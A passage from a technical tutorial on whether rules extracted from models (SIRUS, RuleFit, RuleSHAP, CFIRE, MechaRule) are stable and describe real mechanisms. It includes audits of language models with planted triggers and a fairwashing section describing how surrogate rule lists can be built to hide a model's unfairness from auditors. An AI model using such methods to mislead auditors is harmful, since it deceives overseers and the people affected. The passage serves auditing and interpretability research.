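Rules can also be equivalent without looking alike. Adding 1 to the output when income is at most 18 has the same effect as subtracting 1 when income is above 18, apart from a constant that the intercept absorbs. SIRUS keeps only one rule from such a pair. For other methods, the analyst can use the MCC to compare the inputs on which two rules fire. An MCC close to 1 means the rules nearly always fire together, and an MCC close to −1 means that nearly always exactly one of them fires. Overlap in features is still worth reporting separately,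 because rules about two correlated features can fire on nearly the same inputs.

### Changing the sample and the seed

Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction*, compared a version of SIRUS for numerical outputs with RuleFit on eight data sets. They divided each data set into ten parts, fitted the rules ten times with a different part left out, and averaged the overlap between the resulting lists. To make the comparison fair, they also restricted RuleFit to deciles when measuring its stability. Four of the data sets show the range of results:

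| Data | RuleFit: rules | RuleFit: overlap | SIRUS: rules | SIRUS: overlap | Unexplained variance, RuleFit and SIRUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 0.18 | 12 | 0.69 | 0.55, 0.56 |
| Machine | 44 | 0.23 | 9 | 0.86 | 0.26, 0.29 |
| Housing | 54 | 0.19 | 6 | 0.82 | 0.16, 0.30 |
| Abalone | 58 | 0.31 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.46, 0.66 |

Any two of the ten training sets share eight ninths of their observations, so this is a mild test. Even so, on the diabetes data, fewer than five of RuleFit's 25 rules, on average, stayed the same from one training set to another.

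Bénard and colleagues attribute RuleFit's instability mainly to the LASSO. When several near-identical rules fit almost equally well, a small change in the data can alter which one the LASSO keeps. RuleFit's trees are also random, so even a second run on the same data gives a different list of rules.

SIRUS replaces this selection step with a count. It grows a random forest, typically of several thousand trees, and keeps the rules that appear in more than a chosen share of the trees. It then removes redundant rules and fits the weights with ridge regression, which doesn't drop one of two similar rules. Bénard and colleagues prove that, with enough data and trees, two independent samples will almost certainly give the same list of rules.

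Part of SIRUS's lead comes from how it sets the cut-off. It balances low prediction error against a target of 90% stability, while RuleFit tunes its penalty for prediction alone. This compromise barely increased error on the diabetes data, but on the housing data SIRUS left nearly twice as much variance unexplained as RuleFit. Using about 50 rules instead of six reduced SIRUS's unexplained variance on the housing data from 0.30 to 0.20.

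RuleSHAP uses a LASSO to select its rules from trees that overlap heavily, so it probably has much of RuleFit's instability. A surrogate may be more stable, though, because it fits a model's outputs, which may contain much less noise than the real outcomes that Bénard and colleagues fitted rules to.

Sovrano varied the collection of topics by changing how the pipeline removes near-duplicates. The resulting collections had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.874, which is about 0.93 on the Dice index. The topics therefore hardly changed, but the rules could still have changed much more. In the RuleFit experiment, the training sets overlapped almost as much, at 0.89, but the rule lists overlapped by only 0.18 to 0.59.

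An analyst can apply SIRUS's counting to RuleSHAP by repeating the whole extraction, including the SHAP values, on 50 random subsamples and counting how often each rule reaches the top ten. These counts are more useful than the overlap between full lists of 100 rules or more, because nobody will read most of those rules. The sizes of the coefficients also suggest which rules will be stable. In Sovrano's list for the length of GPT-4o's explanations under the non-convex template, the first rule, which is the planted one, has a coefficient of about 2,006, and the next three have coefficients of 111, 101 and 94. A small change in the data could easily reorder those three but is unlikely to displace the first.

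A low count doesn't prove that a rule is false, especially if the rule is rare or has several conditions. In SIRUS's rules for ozone levels in Los Angeles, the condition "temperature below 65°F" appears in 29% of trees. A rule that combines higher temperatures with low visibility appears in only 6.3%, yet it has the largest weight in the list. Planting a rule with similar coverage and effect, as in the previous section, would show how high a count to expect from a true rule of that kind.

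### Faithful but unstable

High fidelity doesn't protect against this instability. Kim and colleagues tested both properties for the φ-table, their linear surrogate on SHAP-selected features. They trained random forests on seven data sets and refitted each linear model on 50 bootstrap samples, which are samples of the same size drawn from the original inputs with replacement. For bootstrap sample $b$, the relative change in the coefficients is

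$$D^{(b)}=\frac{\lVert\hat\beta^{(b)}-\hat\beta\rVert_2}{\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_2+\epsilon}$$

where $\hat\beta$ holds the original coefficients and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The stability score is the average of $1/(1+D^{(b)})$. Three data sets show how it can differ from fidelity, measured by $R^2$:

| Data | Fidelity | Stability score | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined Cycle Power Plant | 0.976 | 0.988 | 0.012 |
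| California Housing | 0.777 | 0.641 | 0.651 |
| Bike Sharing | 0.400 | 0.887 | 0.134 |

The California Housing surrogate matches its model much more closely than the Bike Sharing surrogate does, but its coefficients are far less stable. When the sample changes, they change by an average of 65% of their overall size. The stability score understates this instability, because a score of 0.5 already corresponds to a change as large as the coefficients themselves.

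Correlated features can make coefficients unstable even when fidelity is high. To prove that neither fidelity nor stability guarantees the other, Kim and colleagues use a model that outputs $x_1+x_2$, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is $\rho$. The correct coefficients are 1 and 1, and the fidelity is perfect. If the covariance with the output is wrong by $\delta$ for $x_1$ and by $-\delta$ for $x_2$, the coefficients change by $\delta/(1-\rho)$ in opposite directions, which is a large change when $\rho$ is close to 1.

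If $\rho=0.95$ and $\delta=0.05$, the change is 1 and the surrogate becomes $2x_1$. It omits $x_2$, although the model relies equally on both features. The surrogate's error, $x_2-x_1$, has a variance of 0.1, and the model's output has a variance of 3.9, so the surrogate's fidelity is still $1-0.1/3.9=0.97$. Many of the candidate rules in RuleFit and RuleSHAP are at least this strongly correlated, so a list of rules can lose a relevant feature while its fidelity hardly changes.

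The bootstrap results probably understate how unstable a full extraction would be, because Kim and colleagues kept the features that SHAP had selected and refitted only the coefficients. A rule learner that started again on each sample could also choose different features and thresholds.

### Checking only the direction of an effect

Sovrano tested RuleSHAP's rules on new topics, without planting a trigger, using Llama-3.1 8B, the smaller of the two Llama models. For each of five random splits, Sovrano extracted rules from one part of the topics and tested them on the rest. The test checked whether each rule's effect had the same direction, for example whether explanations were still longer when the rule applied. Consistency was 1.00 for length and 0.96 for each of readability, sentiment and subjectivity, averaging 0.97. Sovrano concludes that the rules are "stable behavioural regularities".

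This is good evidence that the rules describe tendencies that extend beyond the topics used to find them. It is weaker evidence that the rules are stable, because the test never compares the lists from different splits. Suppose the first split gives the rule that prose is easier to read when a topic's commonality is above 0.5, and the second gives the rule that prose is harder to read when technical complication is above 0.5. If uncommon topics are usually technical, both rules will have the right direction on new topics, even though the two lists share no rules.

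A rule can also pass the test with the wrong threshold. If explanations are longer whenever commonality is at most 0.5, they will also be longer on average when it is at most 0.3, and usually when it is at most 0.7, so all three rules can pass. There are only two possible directions, so even guessing the direction would score about 0.5.

It is also unclear what the score of 0.97 measures. Sovrano defines it as the share of held-out topics on which the observed effect has the expected sign, but an effect is normally a difference between two groups of topics. Sovrano may be comparing each topic's output with the overall average. If so, the rules have very large effects. If a rule raises the mean output by half a standard deviation and the outputs are normally distributed, about 69% of the topics it applies to would be above average. Reaching 96% would take a shift of about 1.75 standard deviations.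 A test that compared group averages would be much easier to pass.

### Changing the attribution method

A direct comparison of rules appears in *CFIRE*, which gives the rules for one neural network trained on blood-donation data. The network predicts whether a person donated during a certain period. CFIRE, which builds its rules from lists of important features, ran once with attributions from LIME and once with integrated gradients. Integrated gradients adds up how steeply a network's output changes as the input moves from a baseline to its actual value. The features here are the time since the last donation (recency), the time since the first (time) and the total amount given:

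| Attributions | Rule for "didn't donate" | Rule for "donated" | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | amount 250–4,250 | recency 1–4 and amount 1,250–8,500 | 0.899 |
| Integrated gradients | recency 0–23 and time 2–98 | amount 4,625–8,500 | 0.895 |

Both lists use amount and recency, and only the second uses time. The Dice index for the features is therefore 0.8, but for the rules it is 0. Recency even helps to predict opposite classes in the two lists. A donor with an amount of 5,000, a recency of 10 and a time of 60 meets neither of the LIME rules and both of the others. The nearly equal F1 scores give no hint of this. (*CFIRE* also prints the LIME rules in another table with an F1 of 0.835, so one of the two scores must be a mistake.)

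The attribution method also affects whether CFIRE produces a usable list at all. Müller and colleagues counted a list as adequate if it had at least one rule for every class and its precision was better than chance. This is a low standard, but the lists for their 700 networks, 50 on each data set, often failed it:

| Data | Failures with KernelSHAP | With LIME | With integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
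| Ionosphere | 49 of 50 | 21 | 6 |
| Steel plate faults | 22 of 50 | 22 | 3 |
| Spambase | 18 of 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Breast-w | 0 of 50 | 0 | 12 |
| The other ten | 6 of 500 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 95 of 700 | 50 | 26 |

Integrated gradients had fewer failures in total, but most of KernelSHAP's failures came from three data sets, and it had none on breast-w, where integrated gradients had twelve. Integrated gradients also had an average F1 of only 0.40 on the wine data, against 0.66 for KernelSHAP and 0.70 for LIME. So no method was the safest choice on every data set. When CFIRE could use the most accurate of the three lists for each network, it failed on only about a dozen networks.

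The problem again doesn't show up in F1. On the ionosphere dataset, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients both averaged an F1 of 0.74, but one method produced an adequate list for only one network and the other for 44.

Some of KernelSHAP's failures may be due to noise. Müller and colleagues gave it 300 samples per explanation, which isn't many for the 57 features of spambase. The number of features can't be the only reason, since KernelSHAP never failed on a breast-cancer data set with 30. An analyst should rerun two attribution methods, each with a new seed and more samples, before concluding that they disagree. If KernelSHAP's rules differ as much from one seed to the next as they do from LIME's, there is no evidence that the methods disagree.

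### Changing how the features are encoded

Splitting the same information across several columns instead of one can change a SHAP ranking even when every prediction stays the same. Suppose a lender records housing in four equally common categories. The model adds 0.4 to an applicant's score for any category except "owner" and another 0.4 for a high income, which half of the applicants have. Housing and income are independent, and the SHAP background applicant is an owner with a low income.

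If housing is a single column, its mean absolute SHAP value is $0.75\times0.4=0.3$, so it ranks above income, whose value is 0.2. If each housing category has its own yes/no column instead, the three non-owner columns have values of $0.25\times0.4=0.1$ each and all rank below income, much as the duplicated age columns did.

RuleSHAP's weights also change. With the standard deviation added to the mean, housing has 54% of the total weight as one column. When it is split into separate columns, each non-owner category has 22%, and together they have 67%. Splitting the column therefore made housing look less important than income in the ranking, but made the trees more likely to test it.

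The encoding also changes the rules a tree can express. With a yes/no column for ownership, "not an owner" is one condition. Analysts often drop that column because the other three determine its value, and the tree then needs several conditions to describe the same applicants. It is safest to add up the SHAP values of columns that encode one feature before taking the absolute value, and to translate the rules back into the original categories before comparing lists.

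When RuleSHAP explains a language model, the rating prompts are part of the encoding. Sovrano rated 80 topics again with differently worded prompts. The ratings agreed exactly in 87.5% of cases and were within one point in 99.8%, but the average rank correlation between prompts was only 0.703. This can happen if most topics get the same few ratings, because exact agreement is then common even by chance.

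Each topic has eleven ratings, so small changes can matter. If each rating had an 87.5% chance of staying the same, independently of the rest, only 23% of topics would keep all eleven unchanged. A one-point change can also move a topic across a threshold. The check is therefore better evidence for the stability of the ratings than for that of the rules. Testing the rules would require rating the whole collection with each prompt and repeating the extraction.

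Sovrano also examined the lookup that replaces made-up ratings with the nearest real topic. In about 23% of 24,576 cases, several topics tied for nearest. Choosing one of them instead of averaging over them changed subjectivity (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.012 to 0.030 and sentiment (−1 to 1) by 0.035 to 0.044. These differences are small, but the figures don't cover explanation length, which has no upper limit and which many of the planted triggers affect.

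### Changing the model

Equally accurate models can reach the same predictions for different reasons, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. *CFIRE* tests for this with the 50 networks on each data set and treats a low standard deviation in F1 as a sign of robustness. CFIRE's standard deviation is 0.05 or less on most data sets. This shows that it can describe many different networks about equally well, but not that it uses the same rules to describe them.

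On the heloc data, which concern credit lines, the lists vary too much in length to overlap closely every time. F1 was 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.02, but the number of terms was 14 with a standard deviation of 10.6, so lists of 4 and 24 terms are both fairly typical. Even if the longer list contained all four terms of the shorter one, their overlap would be only $2\times4/(4+24)=0.29$.

Some of this variation arises because CFIRE can choose a different attribution method for each network. With KernelSHAP alone, the lists averaged 23.3 terms, with a standard deviation of 7.4. Two lists one standard deviation below and above that average, with about 16 and 31 terms, could overlap by at most 0.68.

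Müller and colleagues interpret the varying lengths as CFIRE adapting to each network. That may be correct, but an unstable method would also produce varying lengths. To check, an analyst can run the extraction several times on each network and compare the overlap between runs on the same network with the overlap between runs on different networks. If runs on the same network overlap by 0.8 and runs on different networks by 0.4, the networks probably do behave differently. If both figures are 0.4, the extraction alone is unstable enough to explain the variation.

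The same comparison would help with Sovrano's results for language models without planted triggers. For GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1 8B, one of the main rules is that common topics get more readable prose. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rules on readability instead involve technical complication, conceptual density and interdisciplinarity. GPT-3.5 Turbo may respond to different properties, or the LASSO may have selected different ratings from a correlated group. Repeating the extraction on new samples of GPT-3.5 Turbo's topics would help to decide between these explanations. If the selection was arbitrary, a rule about commonality should appear in some of the runs.

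## Testing whether the rules describe the model's mechanism

A rule can match a model's outputs, reappear in every rerun and still name a feature that the model never uses. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant exactly when feature A is present, for instance a missed payment in the past year. Feature P, perhaps an overdraft, mostly occurs in the same people:

| | A present | A absent |
|---|---|---|
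| P present | 290 | 10 |
| P absent | 10 | 690 |

P agrees with A on 980 of the 1,000 applicants, so the rule "if P, reject" has a fidelity of 98% and an MCC of 0.95. But changing only P for every applicant changes no decisions, while changing only A reverses all 1,000. The rule predicts that changing P would reverse every decision and that changing A would reverse none.

A reader could take "if P, reject" to mean three different things:

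| Claim | How to test it | Result for "if P, reject" |
|---|---|---|
| The rule predicts the model's outputs | Compare the two on inputs that played no part in the extraction | Correct for about 98% |
| The features in the rule cause the outputs | Change one feature, hold the others fixed and run the model again | No output changes |
| The model computes the rule's condition internally | Change the internal values that would carry the condition | P has no role in the computation |

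Fidelity tests only the first claim, and only for inputs like those in the sample. If the lender moves into a country where P and A agree on 60% of applicants, the rule's fidelity drops to 60%, even though the model hasn't changed.

SHAP values protect against this mistake only under some conditions. If the table contains both A and P and the explainer runs the actual model, the marginal SHAP values for an applicant with both features are 0.7 for A and 0 for P. The conditional SHAP values are 0.37 for A and 0.33 for P, because an applicant with P is very likely to have A. If the table doesn't contain A, a rule extracted from recorded outputs will attribute the rejections to P, since nearly all the recorded applicants with P were rejected. The rule will also be very stable, because P is the best available feature in every sample.

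Changing one feature at a time can miss a feature that the model uses. For example, if a model outputs 1 when $x_1$ or $x_2$ is 1, changing $x_1$ at the input (1,1) has no effect. The test therefore has to cover inputs where the other features take different values. The test on P does this because it includes applicants with and without A.

Even testing every possible input can't settle the third claim. For example, one program could add two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and check whether the sum is above 1.5, while another multiplies them. Both output 1 only at (1,1), so testing inputs can't distinguish them. Adding 1 to the sum inside the first program at (1,0) changes its output from 0 to 1, but the second program has no sum to change.

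### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The best-known argument against surrogates concerns stand-in features. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that a surrogate can perform almost identically to a black-box model while using completely different features. The paper's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts whether someone will be arrested again, which US courts use in parole and bail decisions. Most models of this kind use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both, a surrogate could contain the rule that a person is predicted to be arrested because they are black. The rule might predict the model's outputs fairly well and still be wrong about how the model computes them.

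Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's outputs. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. According to Rudin, COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond race's correlations with age and criminal history.

A linear surrogate can make this error. Suppose a model uses only age, and gives a risk score of 1 to the youngest third of people and 0 to the middle and oldest thirds. Suppose also that a group makes up 60% of the youngest third and 20% of each of the others. A straight line can't fit the sudden drop in score after the youngest third, so the best-fitting linear model on age and group partly compensates by adding 0.11 to the score of anyone in the group. A rule learner would do better, since "if in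 the youngest third, then 1" is exactly right and doesn't mention the group. But if the table had no column for age, a rule learner would also have to use the group.

Rudin also argues that a surrogate with 90% agreement is wrong 10% of the time, so nobody can trust it or the model it explains. This seems too strong when the analyst can run the model, because they can compare the two outputs for any applicant and see whether the surrogate is wrong. The comparison doesn't help with a stand-in feature, where the outputs agree but the surrogate gives the wrong reason. Rudin also considers that the more important problem.

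Rudin proposes using a model that people can read in the first place. An algorithm called CORELS learned a list of three rules about age and past crimes that predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. For a lender or a court with a table of meaningful features, such a model is a serious alternative to everything described so far and worth trying before any extraction. This approach doesn't help someone who needs to examine a language model already in use.

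### Rule lists that make an unfair model look fair

In the COMPAS example, a surrogate may have accused a model wrongly. Surrogates can also clear a model wrongly, and a dishonest company could arrange this on purpose. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, built a program called LaundryML that searches for rule lists that agree with a black-box model but look fairer than it is. It changes what CORELS minimises to

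$$(1-\beta)\,\text{error}+\beta\,\text{unfairness}+\lambda K$$

where the error is the rate of disagreement with the black-box model, $K$ is the number of rules, and unfairness is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a positive prediction. A larger $\beta$ gives up more fidelity for a smaller gap. For each setting the program lists 50 rule lists, from which the company can choose the most convenient.

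Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on random forests trained on two data sets. Adult Income comes from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The other data set records offenders in Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. From the rule lists with at most half the forest's gap, they chose the one with the highest fidelity:

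| Data | Groups compared | Gap in the forest's predictions | Gap in the rule list's | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | women and men | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 |
| Recidivism | black and white offenders | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 |

An auditing tool that ranks features by importance put gender second for the forest trained on income data and last for its rule list. On the recidivism data, race ranked fifth for the model and thirteenth for the rule list. Someone who saw only the rule lists would conclude that these features hardly matter to the models.

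The recidivism result is less convincing because the rule list disagrees with the model on one person in four, so it is not a good imitation. Both agreement figures should also be compared with a trivial baseline, because a surrogate that gives everyone the same label has no gap.

High fidelity limits how much a surrogate can hide, but not by much when the affected group is small. Suppose the group is a share $p$ of the population and the surrogate has fidelity $F$. If all the disagreements fall within that group and go in the same direction, they change its rate of positive predictions, and so the gap, by

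$$\frac{1-F}{p}$$

If a surrogate has 98% fidelity and a group makes up a tenth of applicants, all the disagreements with the model could fall within that group and affect 20% of its members. The surrogate could then show equal acceptance rates where the model's differ by 20 percentage points. A short rule list may not be flexible enough to produce an error this large, but the fidelity score can't rule it out.

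Explanations of single decisions are even easier to abuse. In the same experiments, LaundryML searched for a separate rule list for each of 2,634 women whom the income forest had rejected, using only people similar to her. With $\beta=0.9$, it found a list for each woman that matched the forest's decision in her case and had no gap between women and men.

An auditor who tests explanations on people the company didn't know about would still miss most of the manipulated ones. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tried this on four data sets, with four kinds of black-box model and three kinds of surrogate, and found that the surrogates did about as well on new people as on those they were fitted to. Their main figures are for surrogates based on logistic regression. With less than half the black-box model's unfairness, these surrogates kept a fidelity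 above 92% on Adult Income, 96% on bank marketing data, 81% on the recidivism data and 90% on credit card defaults. The credit card result proves little, because the models' unfairness gaps there were already only about 0.01 to 0.04.

The surrogates also matched other models. One that agreed with a neural network on 95% of people in the income data agreed with three models of other kinds on 93% to 95%. A company could therefore replace its model and keep the misleading explanation. The four models compute their answers in quite different ways, so a surrogate's fidelity is weak evidence of how any particular model works.

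An analyst can unintentionally get a list of rules that makes the model look better than it is. CFIRE's two sets of rules for blood donors, with nearly equal F1 scores, showed that fidelity doesn't always determine which features the rules use. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring how much this choice can vary by finding the least unfair surrogate whose error stays below a chosen limit. An analyst can run a similar test for any feature by repeating the extraction without letting the rules use it. If fidelity hardly drops, the feature's absence from the original list is weak evidence that the model ignores it.

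Anyone who can run the model on a sample of people can compute the unfairness gap directly from its outputs, without a surrogate. The attack works on auditors who see only the explanation. Using SHAP values doesn't remove the risk. Aïvodji and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who showed that a dishonest provider can manipulate variants of LIME and SHAP so that they understate a model's unfairness.

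*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) is about manipulating users' trust through misleading explanations. It examines whether a surrogate can match a black-box model closely while using very different features that look harmless. The example of the missed payment and the overdraft shows why this could mislead a careful reader. If the reader objected to A, a list that mentions only P would seem acceptable, and it would match the model's decisions 98% of the time when the reader checked.

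### What a summary of behaviour is still good for

The rule "if P, reject" can still be useful. Suppose P is membership of some group, and the model rejects 290 of the 300 members (97%) and 10 of the 700 other applicants (1.4%). A regulator concerned with outcomes would want to know this difference, which exists whether or not the model has ever received P as an input. But a rejected applicant who asks what to change needs to know what caused the rejection, and the rule would mislead them.

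Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, which leaves room for this use. Under that name, the rule about P is correct as long as it is reported with the sample, the version of the model and the fidelity. Günther and colleagues recommend something similar for explanations of single outputs, which can become informative if the provider also guarantees that they hold in a whole neighbourhood of the input. A rule already states the region it applies to, so a reader can test it on new inputs from that region.

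Sovrano is equally careful about RuleSHAP, which aims to recover conditions from observed responses, not to identify mechanisms in the model's weights. The paper calls the extracted rules "audit hypotheses to be validated with targeted counterfactual tests", but it also describes them as belief-driven heuristics and behavioural triggers, which sounds like a claim about causes. "Trigger" is accurate for the planted triggers, because the wrapper acts on the ratings, but the condition is then in the wrapper and not in the language model. For a model's ordinary behaviour, it is still a hypothesis that the condition in a rule triggers the response.

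### What the prompting test proves

Sovrano also used the rules to change a model's behaviour, which could look like a test of whether they describe its mechanism. Using RuleSHAP on Llama-3.1 8B with no trigger planted, Sovrano found a rule that the model writes more subjective explanations of topics it rates as conceptually dense, uncommon, very negative and not very neutral. The rule applied to 173 topics. Sovrano asked the model to explain these topics again, instructing it to be strictly objective and avoid opinions and emotive language. The average subjectivity score fell from 0.53 to 0.15.

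The instruction clearly worked, because the average fell by 0.38, which is too much to be explained by how the rule was selected. A rule chosen for its high average will usually have a slightly lower average in a new set of answers, but with a standard deviation of 0.37 over 173 topics, the standard error of the average is only about 0.03.

Sovrano told the model to be objective only on topics where the rule fired, so the drop in subjectivity doesn't show whether the rule is right. A model given that instruction will probably become more objective about any topic. Suppose Sovrano had also given the instruction on 173 other topics, and their average subjectivity had fallen from 0.30 to 0.08. The instruction would then have removed a little over 70% of the subjectivity in both groups, and the rule would only have identified topics that were more subjective to begin with.

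Sovrano's other results make this explanation more likely. There were four such tests, two for subjectivity and two for readability, where the instruction was to write simply. The Gunning-Fog index is higher for harder prose:

| Output | Topics on which the rule fires | Number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | dense, uncommon, negative, low neutrality | 173 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
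| Subjectivity | low controversy, medium neutrality | 55 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Gunning-Fog | uncommon, negative, low neutrality | 225 | 19.8 | 14.6 |
| Gunning-Fog | common, positive, controversial, not technical, medium neutrality | 300 | 19.1 | 14.6 |

One readability rule describes uncommon, negative topics, and the other describes common, positive ones. The same instruction lowered the index by about five points in both groups, as we'd expect if the instruction works on most topics regardless of their ratings.

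Testing the rule requires topics that don't meet all four of its conditions. The best ones meet three, such as dense, uncommon topics with low neutrality that the model doesn't rate as negative. If their explanations are just as subjective, negativity doesn't belong in the rule. This comparison still can't separate negativity from whatever else negative topics have in common. To get closer to a cause, an experimenter could describe the same topic in a more and a less negative way, have the model rate both versions, and check whether subjectivity changes with the rating. It is hard to change only the negativity rating this way, because a new description changes more than one rating at once.

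The prompting test does support a practical use. Someone who wants more neutral answers can add the instruction only where the rule applies. The rule has to find the right topics for this, whether or not its features cause the model's behavior. Sovrano notes that the instructions can also change other qualities of the text, such as its length, so those need checking too.

### Looking for the rule inside the model

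Testing the third claim requires access to a model's internal values. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) present a method for doing this, MechaRule, in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*. MechaRule uses RuleSHAP at the start and again at the end. Their clearest experiments are on arithmetic. They gave three open language models every addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problem of the form "a + b =" with whole numbers from 0 to 299, excluding division by zero. There are about 359,000 such problems, and a model's answer to each is either right or wrong.

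They had reason to expect rules here. Nikankin and colleagues had reported in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with many small heuristics instead of one general procedure. For example, some internal units respond to numbers that end in 0 and others to results in a certain range, and each makes some answers a little more likely.

Arithmetic also avoids a problem that RuleSHAP had with topics, where many combinations of ratings had no real topic close to them. The arithmetic data contain every pair of numbers, so the result of changing the first number while keeping the second is always available.

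MechaRule works in four stages:

1. A language model compares problems that the model under study got right with ones it got wrong, and suggests yes/no tests such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200". RuleSHAP, with its LASSO switched off, combines these tests into rules that predict whether an answer will be right.
2. For each rule, the program selects a small, varied set of problems that match it and a set that don't. An attribution method then draws up a list of activations that may matter.
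3. The program replaces activations with baseline values and counts how many answers flip from right to wrong, or from wrong to right.
4. For each influential activation, RuleSHAP runs again and looks for a new rule that predicts which answers flip when the program replaces it.

An activation is a number that a model computes on the way to its output. These models process text in layers, and in each layer a small network called a multilayer perceptron adds a list of activations to the model's running representation of the text. MechaRule replaces individual activations in that list with their averages over 256 prompts. It does this only while the model writes its answer, not while it reads the problem.

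Let $\delta_+$ be the share of answers that flip among problems that match the starting rule, and $\delta_-$ the share among those that don't. Sovrano and colleagues call an activation an agonist, or influential, if

$$\max(\delta_+,\delta_-)\ge 0.2$$

The difference $\delta_+-\delta_-$ measures how specific the activation is to the rule. For example, an activation with shares of 0.6 and 0.1 matters mainly where the rule applies, while one with shares of 0.6 and 0.6 matters just as much elsewhere.

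Replacing tens of thousands of activations one by one would take too long, so the program replaces a whole group at once. If the group could still contain an influential activation, the program splits it in two and tests each half. In one layer of Qwen2-7B, replacing 475 activations together left almost no correct answers. Replacing only one half of the group left over 80% of answers correct. The program narrowed the other half down to a single activation. Replacing that activation left 3% of answers correct on problems that matched the rule and none on the rest.

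The effect is striking, but it isn't specific to the rule. The answer to practically every problem depends on this one activation, and replacing an activation that the model needs to write any number at all would give the same result. Breaking a behaviour by replacing an activation shows that the behaviour depends on that activation, but it doesn't show that the activation carries out the step in the rule.

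### How many activations get a good rule

Across the arithmetic problems and a second task, the search found 1,749 influential activations. For 399 of them, or 23%, the new rule predicted the flips on held-out problems with an MCC of at least 0.70. Arithmetic alone did better, with 241 of 485:

| Model | Problems answered correctly | Influential activations | Good rule on held-out problems | Good rule on all eligible problems |
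|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 41 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 10 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 224 |

A rule with an MCC of 0.70 can still make many mistakes. Suppose replacing an activation flips 200 of 1,000 answers. A rule that predicts flips on 200 problems reaches 0.70 if 152 of those predictions are correct. It then misses 48 real flips and predicts 48 that don't happen.

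In the last two columns, 114 of Qwen2-7B's activations pass the held-out test, but only 41 pass on all the data. This is odd because rules usually score worse on held-out data than on data that include the training problems. The two counts use separately selected rules, so they don't have to match, but the difference suggests that the held-out problems were easier in some way, or that choosing the best combination of conditions raised the held-out scores. Anyone relying on the 114 should check in the released code which problems the program used to choose the conditions. Nearly half of the 241 good rules come from GPT-J, which gets only one problem in fifty right, so there is little correct arithmetic for those rules to explain.

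A rule about when an activation matters is also a surrogate, fitted to flips instead of outputs, so the stand-in problem can return here. "The result is between 175 and 200" may predict the flips well because it overlaps with the real condition, which might concern the digits of one of the numbers and may not be among the suggested tests. Since the data contain every pair of numbers, an analyst can often tell two such conditions apart by looking at the problems where their predictions differ. Sovrano and colleagues say that a good rule is evidence of an interpretable trigger but doesn't prove that the mechanism works by that rule alone.

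### Starting from unfaithful rules

To find out whether the starting rules matter, Sovrano and colleagues repeated the search from rules that were wrong on purpose. They shuffled the labels before the first extraction, so that the rules no longer had anything to do with the model's successes and failures. Two further versions used no starting rule at all, only clusters of similar internal states, or kept the rules but picked the test problems at random. The counts cover both tasks:

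| Start of the search | Activations with any rule | Good rule on held-out data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleSHAP's rules | 1,486 | 399 | 27% |
| Clusters, no rule | 1,211 | 342 | 28% |
| RuleSHAP's rules, random test problems | 1,170 | 258 | 22% |
| Rules from shuffled labels | 242 | 124 | 51% |

When the search started from unfaithful rules, it found less than a third as many good rules as when it started from faithful ones. So the search depends on a sensible division of the problems, which supports the idea that faithful rules point towards real internal differences. But the clusters did almost as well without any starting rules, leading to 342 good rules. RuleSHAP's starting rules added 57 more, an increase of 17%.

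In the last column, of the activations that got any rule, a higher share got a good one when the search started from shuffled labels. Unfaithful starting rules therefore reduced how many activations the search found without making the final rules worse, because the last stage fits new rules to real flips and doesn't use the starting rule. The 124 are therefore not false discoveries, but they do show that a good final rule doesn't confirm the starting rule that led to it. Confirming a starting rule requires showing that replacing an activation mostly flips answers where that rule applies, which $\delta_+-\delta_-$ measures.

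### What the search can miss

Sovrano and colleagues checked the pooled search, which replaces activations in groups, against a complete search that replaced every activation on the list individually for one starting rule in each setting. In arithmetic, the pooled search found 456 of the 596 activations that turn right answers wrong, including all 89 that flip at least half of the answers. It found only 24 of the 207 that turn wrong answers right. Replacing a whole group at once tends to damage the answer, which can hide a member whose replacement alone would have corrected it. The pooled search needed only about 2% as many replacements as the complete one, but its failure to find an activation that corrects errors is very weak evidence that none exists.

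The paper also reports that replacing the influential activations can correct up to 72.8% of Qwen2-7B's arithmetic errors. This standard is generous because it counts an error as corrected if any of 135 replacements, tried one at a time, gives the right answer. If each replacement independently had a 1% chance of correcting any given error, 74% of errors would count as corrected. Correcting errors in practice would require knowing in advance which activation to replace.

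Internal attributions poorly predicted the effects of replacing activations. In Qwen2-7B, 42 of the 50 activations with the strongest replacement effects were in two early layers. None of the top 50 activations according to the second stage's attribution method, a relative of integrated gradients, were in those layers, and 37 were in a single late layer. Sovrano and colleagues interpret this as a difference between being close to the output and being necessary for it. They use the attributions only to shorten the list of candidates, much as RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to screen features.

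The choice of baseline value affects this test, as it does SHAP values. An activation may never take its average value, so some flips may come from putting the model in an unnatural state. When Sovrano and colleagues instead used the recorded value closest to the average, the number of Qwen2-7B's activations with a rule fell from 135 to 50. Someone repeating this work should try both replacements and put more trust in activations that pass with both.

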